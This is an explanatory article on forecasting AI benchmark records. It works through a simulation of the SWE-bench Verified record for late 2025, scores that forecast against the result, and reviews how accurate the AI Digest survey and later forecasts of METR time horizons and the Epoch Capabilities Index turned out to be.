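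### The simulation

1. Include the promised Anthropic model. Draw the number of other models from a Poisson distribution (the distribution of counts when events arrive at random) with an average of 2.
2. Draw a gain for each model from the bell curve, and add it to the capped log-odds of 74.5%, which are ln(0.745/0.205) = 1.290.
3. Convert each result L to a score with 0.95/(1 + e^(−L)), so that no model can pass the ceiling.
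4. Draw a release date for each of the other models, evenly spread over the four months, and a lag of zero or one month.
5. Discard scores that would appear after 31 December, and discard 40% of OpenAI's scores under the rule.
6. Take the highest remaining score. If it is below 74.5%, the record stays at 74.5%.
7. Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results.

In one run, the promised model might gain 0.10 and score 76.1%. An OpenAI model gains 0.41, but it is tested on 477 tasks, so its score doesn't count. A second Anthropic model gains 0.33 in November and scores 79.3%, which is the record for that run.

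This simulation is simple enough to check with a formula. Let q be the chance that a single model scores above some value r. The promised model fails to do so with probability 1 − q. Of the other two models, 70% pass the rule on average and 97.5% of those arrive in time, which leaves 2 × 0.7 × 0.975 = 1.365. So

P(record ≤ r) = (1 − q) × e^(−1.365q).

For r = 74.5%, q is 0.72 and the formula gives 0.28 × 0.37, or about 10%. The complete forecast is:

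| Chance of no new record | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 83.2% |

The 10th percentile equals the starting record because slightly more than a tenth of the runs end there.

### How much weight should the trend get?

With the same 95% ceiling, straight lines through the past three, six and twelve months give 76.7%, 79.7% and 82.9%. The six-month figure is almost the same as the simulated median. Pimpale and colleagues projected 87%, above the simulation's 90th percentile. They expected the record to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. By the end of August, forecasters already had some reason to doubt such fast projections. The scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, according to AI Futures Project, and the record was more than ten points short of that.

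The simulation becomes less reliable over longer periods because it draws the score of a model released in month ten from the same bell curve as one released in month one, so it doesn't expect later models to score higher. A twelve-month run with nine models instead of three gives a median of only 82.0%, while the six-month trend line reaches 86.8%. The trend is the better guide for a year-long forecast.

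A model from economics helps to put a number on this. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and described the logarithm of each cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ is the steady change per period and nₜ is a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest value. On average this predicted better than fitting a line through all the data, especially over short horizons.

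After h periods, the steady part of the change is μh. If each shock has standard deviation K, the random part has standard deviation K√h, because independent shocks partly cancel. The steady part therefore grows faster. One reasonable weight for the trend is the steady part's share of the expected squared change:

w = (μh)² / ((μh)² + K²h) = h / (h + K²/μ²).

The SWE-bench Verified record rose by an average of 0.081 a month (μ) in capped log-odds between January and August 2025, and the standard deviation of its monthly changes (K) was 0.149. K²/μ² is therefore about 3.4 months, so the trend gets a weight of 23% for a one-month forecast, 54% for four months and 78% for a year, with the remaining weight going to the simulation.

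These weights are rough. Eight months is very little data, and the jump in May accounts for most of both the average and the variation. Shocks to a record also can't be negative, although the random walk assumes they can. A higher weight on the trend doesn't make it more accurate in absolute terms, because any error in the monthly pace is also multiplied by h.

Averaging in log-odds with 54% on the trend gives these medians:

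| Window for the trend | Trend alone | Combined with the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76.7% | 78.0% |
| 6 months | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| 12 months | 82.9% | 81.5% |

The six-month line would change the median by only 0.1 points, so the simulated forecast needs no adjustment. A forecaster who trusted the twelve-month line would raise every simulated new record until the median reached 81.5%, and leave the runs without a new record at 74.5%.

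### Which inputs matter?

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others.

| Change | No new record | Median | At least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 79.5% | 44% |
| One other model on average, not two | 17% | 78.6% | 34% |
| Four other models on average | 4% | 80.6% | 59% |
| Average gain of 0.04 | 21% | 77.7% | 25% |
| Average gain of 0.30 | 5% | 81.1% | 64% |
| Ceiling of 90% | 10% | 79.0% | 36% |
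| No ceiling below 100% | 11% | 79.8% | 48% |
| None of OpenAI's scores count | 20% | 78.2% | 31% |
| All of OpenAI's scores count | 7% | 80.1% | 51% |
| Every score takes a month to appear | 13% | 79.1% | 40% |

The average gain affects the forecast most. The two values tested are one standard error (0.29/√5 = 0.13) below and above 0.17, so five past launches aren't enough to determine whether the median should be nearer 78% or 81%. The ceiling has little effect, as in the earlier trend forecasts, because the test also recalculates the past gains for each ceiling.

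The forecast can also change a lot while the median barely moves. GPT-4.1 is the only weak model among the five, and arguably it was never meant to compete for the record. Without it, the average gain rises to 0.30, the standard deviation falls to 0.07, and there are 2.5 launches per four months instead of three. The median is 79.4%, almost the same as before, but the 80% interval shrinks from 74.5–83.2% to 78.2–80.4%, and the chance of no new record falls to almost zero. Four past scores don't justify that much certainty. With so little data, it's worth checking how a single case affects the interval as well as the median.

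### Updating when news arrives

After news, the forecaster should change the input it affects and rerun the simulation. The three examples below are invented, and each starts from the original forecast.

OpenAI announces that it will launch a new model on 15 October and report results on all 500 tasks. There are now two definite models, and the expected number of further OpenAI launches falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The chance of no new record drops from 10% to 4%, and the median rises to 80.0%. The change is small because the forecast already assumed that OpenAI would probably release something.

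Suppose a screenshot shows the promised Anthropic model scoring 78%, and the forecaster thinks the leak is 70% likely to be real. The chance of no new record falls to 3%, but the chance of reaching 80% also falls, from 44% to 32%. If the leak is real, only the other models can reach 80%, and the chance that at least one does is 27%. If it's fake, the chance stays at 44%. The new forecast is 0.7 × 27% + 0.3 × 44%, or about 32%.

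If OpenAI postpones all its launches until January, the chance of no new record doubles to 20% and the median falls to 78.2%, exactly as if none of OpenAI's scores counted.

The actual news in September 2025 was mixed. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a coding version of GPT-5, which scored 74.5% according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches GPT-5-Codex* and so didn't raise the record. But OpenAI now described reporting scores on 477 tasks as its past practice, which suggested that its future scores would count. On 29 September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the record to 77.2%.

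On 30 September, a forecaster would start from 77.2%, remove the promised model, and expect 2.25 launches in the remaining three months, all of them eligible. With the same bell curve for gains, the median becomes 81.2% and the chance of reaching 80% rises from 44% to 62%. The chance that the record doesn't move again is 21%, up from the original 10%, because less time is left and no launch is certain any more.

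### "At least 80%?"

To answer a threshold question, the forecaster counts the runs that reach the threshold. For a threshold of 80%, q is 0.23, so the formula gives 1 − 0.77 × e^(−0.315), or 44%. The median of 79.5% shows only that the probability is below 50%.

The question's wording affects the forecast when the threshold is this close to the median. A score of exactly 80%, or 400 solved tasks, has about a 2% chance and would count for "at least 80%" but not for "above 80%".

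A different rule about attempts would change the forecast much more. Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?* can be resolved from official announcements and has no stated rule on the number of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 80.2% in May with parallel attempts. If there is a 10% chance that the person resolving the question accepts such scores, the forecast rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 44%, or about 50%, and if that person is certain to accept them, the answer is already Yes.

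The simulation's main weakness is at high thresholds, where it gives only a 2% chance of reaching 85% and almost none of reaching 90%. Other forecasters had thought 90% quite plausible. When Manifold closed a prize version of *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* in February 2025, traders gave a 29% chance of a score of 90% or more. On Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), the median forecast date for reaching 90% was at one point 21 September 2025, based on 13 forecasters. Those forecasts were too optimistic, as the August record already suggested, but a near-zero chance is too low.

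The bell curve makes very large jumps almost impossible. Adding a 3% chance that each model jumps straight to 90% raises the chance of reaching 85% from 2% to 9%, but moves the median only from 79.5% to 79.8%.

### Scoring the forecast

The record on 31 December was 80.9%, set by Claude Opus 4.5 in November. *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025) also lists 77.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

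For yes/no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* defines it as

BS = (F − y)²,

where F is the forecast probability and y is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Lower is better. The record did reach 80%, so the 44% forecast scores (0.44 − 1)² = 0.31. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so on this question the simulation did worse than a coin toss.

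Percentiles need a different measure, called quantile loss or pinball loss. For the τ-quantile forecast Q (τ is 0.1 for the 10th percentile) and the result y,

loss = τ × (y − Q) if y is above Q,
loss = (1 − τ) × (Q − y) otherwise.

Errors above and below the result have different weights because a 10th percentile should usually be below the result. The penalty is 0.5 for being 5 points too low and 4.5 for being 5 points too high.

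| Percentile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 74.5% | 0.1 × 6.4 | 0.64 |
| 50th | 79.5% | 0.5 × 1.4 | 0.70 |
| 90th | 83.2% | 0.1 × 2.3 | 0.23 |

The average loss is 0.52. A forecaster who was certain of no change, and so gave 74.5% for all three percentiles, would have an average loss of 3.2. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) doubles each loss before averaging, which gives 1.05 here. On that scale, the loss for a single-number forecast is its distance from the result in points.

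Both measures are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. But a bad forecast can still score well on a single result. The overconfident version without GPT-4.1 had an 80% interval of 78.2–80.4%, which missed the result. Its average loss was still only 0.49, slightly better than 0.52, because the interval was narrow and the miss was small. If no model had beaten Sonnet 4.5's 77.2%, the overconfident version would have had the higher loss, 0.77 against 0.67.

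One outcome therefore can't validate the method, which has to be tested by averaging scores over many forecasts. The 80.9% is inside the simulation's 80% interval, but it would also be inside many worse intervals. Epoch AI was similarly cautious about the AI Digest survey's median of 88%, suggesting that the overshoot might be chance and that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much.

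A forecaster can learn a bit more by checking the inputs as well as the result. OpenAI and Anthropic launched at least five contenders in the four months, counting special coding versions, compared with the three expected in the simulation. The four with scores given here (GPT-5-Codex, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5) gained 0.22 on average, not far from the assumed 0.17. The forecast was probably too low mainly because the simulation included too few launches.

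Hindsight may also have shaped this example. All the scores behind it were public by 31 August 2025, but the decisions about how to use them were made after the result was known. For example, the table of past gains compares the models released from May to August with o3's 69.1%. Under the strict 500-task rule, o3 doesn't count, and the record at the end of April was 64.6%. Using 64.6% raises the average gain to 0.31 and the standard deviation to 0.37. The median then becomes 81.8% and the chance of reaching 80% becomes 67%, which would have improved the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.11. Both choices are defensible, but someone who already knows the result can't be sure they chose fairly.

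## How accurate have these forecasts been?

The largest public test of benchmark forecasts is the AI Digest survey for 2025. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its posts on X and its newsletter, so they already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, though four out of five of that group had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI thinks the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else in the world.

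The survey's combined forecast is the median of the respondents' medians. The table compares it with a forecast of no change from the starting score. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Error of the median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.53 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | −25.9 |
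| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 | −47 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | −48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | −38.7 |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40. A forecast of no change is easy to beat over a year when every record rose so much. The comparison also depends on the starting scores, three of which were out of date or disputed. If the starting scores are replaced with o3's announced scores on SWE-bench Verified (71.7%) and FrontierMath (24%), and the 45% on Cybench that the organisers had missed, the average error of the no-change forecast falls to 28 points. On SWE-bench Verified alone it falls to 9.2 points, not much worse than the median forecast's 7.1.

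Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39).

### Did the 80% intervals contain the results?

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and fewer than two in five did.

| Question | Respondents | Valid 80% intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
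| RE-Bench | 380 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 378 | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 345 | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 352 | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 353 | 132 | 76.5% |
| AI companies' revenue | 317 | 111 | 57.7% |

Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. That is almost exactly what good calibration would produce, but it is weaker evidence than 684 independent results would be. All 146 people who gave an interval for SWE-bench Verified were forecasting the same result, so if their intervals had been identical, they would all have been right or all have been wrong. The table covers only five outcomes, and even those aren't independent, because one strong model can set records on several benchmarks.

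The people who gave intervals may also have been more careful than those who didn't. The shares don't show how wide the intervals were, and an interval from 10% to 95% would have contained every percentage result in the survey. For OSWorld, Epoch AI's discussion still uses the result from before its correction, 66.3%, so the 85.8% may be based on that figure too. If so, the correction would change any interval that ended between 66.3% and 72.6% from right to wrong.

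The benchmark intervals are at least some evidence that forecasters were not grossly overconfident. Chatfield's warning that intervals tend to be too narrow fits the revenue question much better. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on such questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

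### Where the survey's errors came from

Epoch AI thinks forecasters missed by 20 points on Cybench mainly because they neglected the existing trend and believed labs would hide high scores.

The starting score probably contributed to the error as well. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points from 35%, but the true record was 45%. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

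Respondents who were cautious about OSWorld thought its tasks needed a good understanding of images, where language models are weak. But a model can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface, though few people probably knew this at the time. The benchmark's maintainers also revised most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents had forecast scores on a test that was partly different from the one they knew.

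Some people forecast impossibly high scores on RE-Bench. The estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks average 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects that the respondents who forecast higher had never considered this limit.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, very close to the actual result, because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 people in the final ranking, 138 had forecast before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project. The earlier group's median was roughly 10%, about 30 points too low, and the later group's was roughly 50%, about 10 points too high. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before the announcement, its median would have been about 30 points too low.

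The later group's overshoot may have come partly from mixing scores from two evaluators. Its starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the result was decided by Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. If the group had started 5 points lower and expected the same gain, its error would have been about half as large.

### Four forecasts that were too high

Other forecasters also expected more from SWE-bench Verified than it delivered in 2025.

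| Forecast | When made | Predicted record | Actual record | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | November 2024 to January 2025 | 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 7.1 points |
| A small group on Metaculus | February 2025 | 94.2% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 13.3 points |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Early 2025 | 87% by January 2026 | 80.9% | 6.1 points |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 10.5 points |

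The Metaculus figure deserves the least weight. At another time, the median from five forecasters on the site was 79.8%, which shows how much such a small group's median depends on who takes part.

Four misses in the same direction suggest a shared mistake, and the obvious candidate is the use of o3's announced score. That score explains most of the error in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, gives its starting point as 72%, but the record was only about 64% when the scenario came out, as Aaron Staley pointed out in a reply on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, and the record rose by 9.9, from 64.6% to 74.5%. Adding 13 points to the true starting record gives 77.6%, which is 3.1 points too high. The other 7.4 points of the error came from the starting score.

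That explanation doesn't fit the other forecasts. Some survey respondents started from 72%, but others started from the old figure of 55%, which should have made their forecasts too low. Pimpale and colleagues based their forecast of 87% on the trend in Elo ratings, when the best public system in their comparison scored 62.2%.

Other reasons survey respondents gave for high forecasts were that coding tasks suited reasoning models, that labs were optimising for this benchmark in particular, and that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks all of these were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the record didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty tasks can't have been the main obstacle, since later models scored well above 80.9%.

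All four forecasts were made between late November 2024 and April 2025, during or soon after the record's fastest rise. Anyone who expected roughly the pace of autumn 2024 to continue would have forecast too high, whatever their reasoning. So the four misses together are only slightly stronger evidence than one miss would be.

Measured in time, the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues was only three or four months early, since Opus 4.7 passed their predicted 87% in April 2026. That is a small error for a forecast made a year ahead, but it is about as long as the whole horizon of a four-month forecast.

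*AI 2027* made many predictions besides this one. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario's numbers for 2025, it estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. That figure comes from averaging by category. The plain average of the 15 individual predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted.

The grade for the METR time horizon forecast depends on which version is used. Progress was at 66% of the pace in the scenario's first published graph, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in a central path from the forecasters' model at the time. Quoting only one of these numbers could make the forecast look much too fast or almost exactly right.

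### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey despite overestimating almost every benchmark. On 14 January 2026, Cotra published new forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The median forecast for the longest METR time horizon reported by the end of the year was 24 hours, when the record was 4 hours 49 minutes. The 20th percentile was 15 hours, and the 80th was a level too long for METR to measure well, perhaps 40 hours in reality.

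Cotra later explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours because of signs that progress had recently sped up.

That adjustment soon looked too small. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three weeks after the forecast, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's new guess for the end-of-year time horizon was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

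Neither forecast has a clear result. METR introduced a new set of tasks on 29 January, two weeks after the first forecast, and by summer that set was too easy as well. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. It could say only that the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the trend.

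Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November. According to Faisal's account of the update, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was far too low, but the 80th percentile was about right. The March guess may turn out slightly too high. If the record doubles every 3.6 months from Astra's release in early September, it would reach 100 hours in late January 2027. A stronger model released since Astra could already exceed 100 hours.

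Cotra's median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was 169. This extended the existing trend by a year, since the record was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index.

### Did the ECI's scale move?

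Comparing 174 with 169 makes sense only if the scale stayed about the same, but Epoch AI warns that it may revisit the two reference scores that set the scale.

Epoch AI has changed its method at least twice. Aigazine reports that it began using each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring the settings separately. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian calculation. Bogaart and colleagues report that this switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

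Re-estimation barely changed the older scores. Cotra gave the record in January as 154, and Epoch AI's data from September 2026 put it at 153.1 for the end of November 2025. Recent scores changed more. Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September and 169 in November. If re-estimation also added 3 points to Fable 5.2's score, it would have scored about 171 on the September scale, which is still above Cotra's median. The forecast was therefore too low by between 2 and 5 points.

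Traders on Manifold came closer, though they forecast later. Their market copies the ECI question from AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Manifold prices implied a median of about 172 in March and about 174 in April, if the probability is spread evenly within each range. The range from 170 to 175 was the most likely both times, at 29% and 28%. The question is still open, and in April traders gave a 45% chance of a record of 175 or more.

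Some forecasts of real tasks were also too cautious. Cotra had named five tasks that AI would probably manage by the end of 2026 and five harder ones that it probably wouldn't. In an August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Several AI systems had got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, though none had organised a wedding. Cotra noted that most of the chosen tasks were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

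Professional forecasters' predictions may also have been too low. gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End* (2026) reports that in early May 2026, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on past questions, expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of the year. This is METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Mythos reached that level the same month. The article is AI-generated, so its account should be read with some caution.

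### What is known about horizons of a few months?

Nearly all of these forecasts looked eight months to a year ahead. One of the few exceptions is the forecast of 85% in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 for the middle of that year. It missed by 10.5 points, mostly because it started from the wrong score.

Epoch AI's trend line for the ECI was almost exactly right for GPT-6 Astra but about 6 points too low for Claude Fable 5.2 two months later. Epoch AI's index-based prediction of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about two hours too low. That model was already out, so the error did not come from misjudging release dates or the pace of progress.

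A seven-month forecast for FrontierMath was wrong in the opposite direction. In May 2025, Epoch AI's survey analyst expected the record to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of both would score close to 75%. The record reached only 40.7%. The analyst blames the error on reading too much into o3's sudden jump and trusting the difficulty levels. Models sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem with an informal argument, so the levels don't cleanly separate what a model can solve from what it can't.

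Market prices could fill the gap, but only if someone records them when the question opens, because prices just before it closes reflect months of news. The simulated forecast for SWE-bench Verified shows how much the timing matters. On 31 August 2025 it gave a 44% chance that the record would reach 80%, and on 30 September it gave 62%. After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, the answer was certain. The Brier scores for the three dates are 0.31, 0.14 and 0, so the last forecast alone would make the method look perfect.

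Kalshi's contract on the best coding model will be a proper test because the traders' and the expert panel's August forecasts are both on record. The result will be only weak evidence of which group forecasts better, since it is a single outcome.

The survey's large advantage over a forecast of "no change" may not hold for short periods. Claude Opus 4.5 set the SWE-bench Verified record at 80.9% on 24 November 2025. Over the next three months, the record rose by at most half a point, according to Anthropic's published scores. Extending the trend of the previous six months, when the record gained 8.2 points, would have predicted 85.0%, so "no change" would have been much more accurate. But the same method missed by only 0.2 points when applied on 31 August.

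Trend lines did better in the four-month backtest on the ECI, with about half the average error of "no change". An index is easier to forecast than a single benchmark because it combines dozens of tests, so a new model's result on any one of them matters less. But the backtest used scores calculated later, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

### Do forecasters usually underestimate progress?

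The 2025 survey's medians were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-bench Verified and about right on the other two benchmarks. On the percentage benchmarks, they were 6.6 points too low on average, but only 2.1 points too low without Cybench. Respondents most clearly underestimated revenue, which is a measure of practical use. These results don't fit either part of what Cotra describes as conventional wisdom, that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI is in practice.

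The survey's respondents were unusually bullish, so its results don't show how accurate other groups' forecasts were. Most people may have expected too little progress.

The forecasts for 2026 give the claim more support. Cotra's medians were too low on both measures, and so, apparently, was the superforecasters' estimate. But these errors probably share a cause, the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this "seems like what has been obviously happening". The acceleration was harder to see in January, when Cotra noticed the signs but added only a few hours to the trend.

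In both 2025 and 2026, forecasters seem to have expected the recent pace of progress to continue. In early 2025, scores on SWE-bench Verified had just risen very fast, and forecasts for the benchmark were too high when progress slowed. A year later, forecasters extended the trends of 2025, and their forecasts were too low when progress sped up. The *AI 2027* team has revised its views in both directions. It lengthened its timelines during 2025. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that the speedup of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

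Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines also makes underestimates easier to notice. A record can't fall, so a forecast can be proved too low as soon as a model passes it, but it can't be proved too high until the deadline. Cotra declared the time-horizon forecast too low ten months early, whereas a forecast of 400 hours could still have come true until 31 December. Mid-year reviews will therefore overrepresent underestimates, and most of the evidence about 2026 comes from such reviews.
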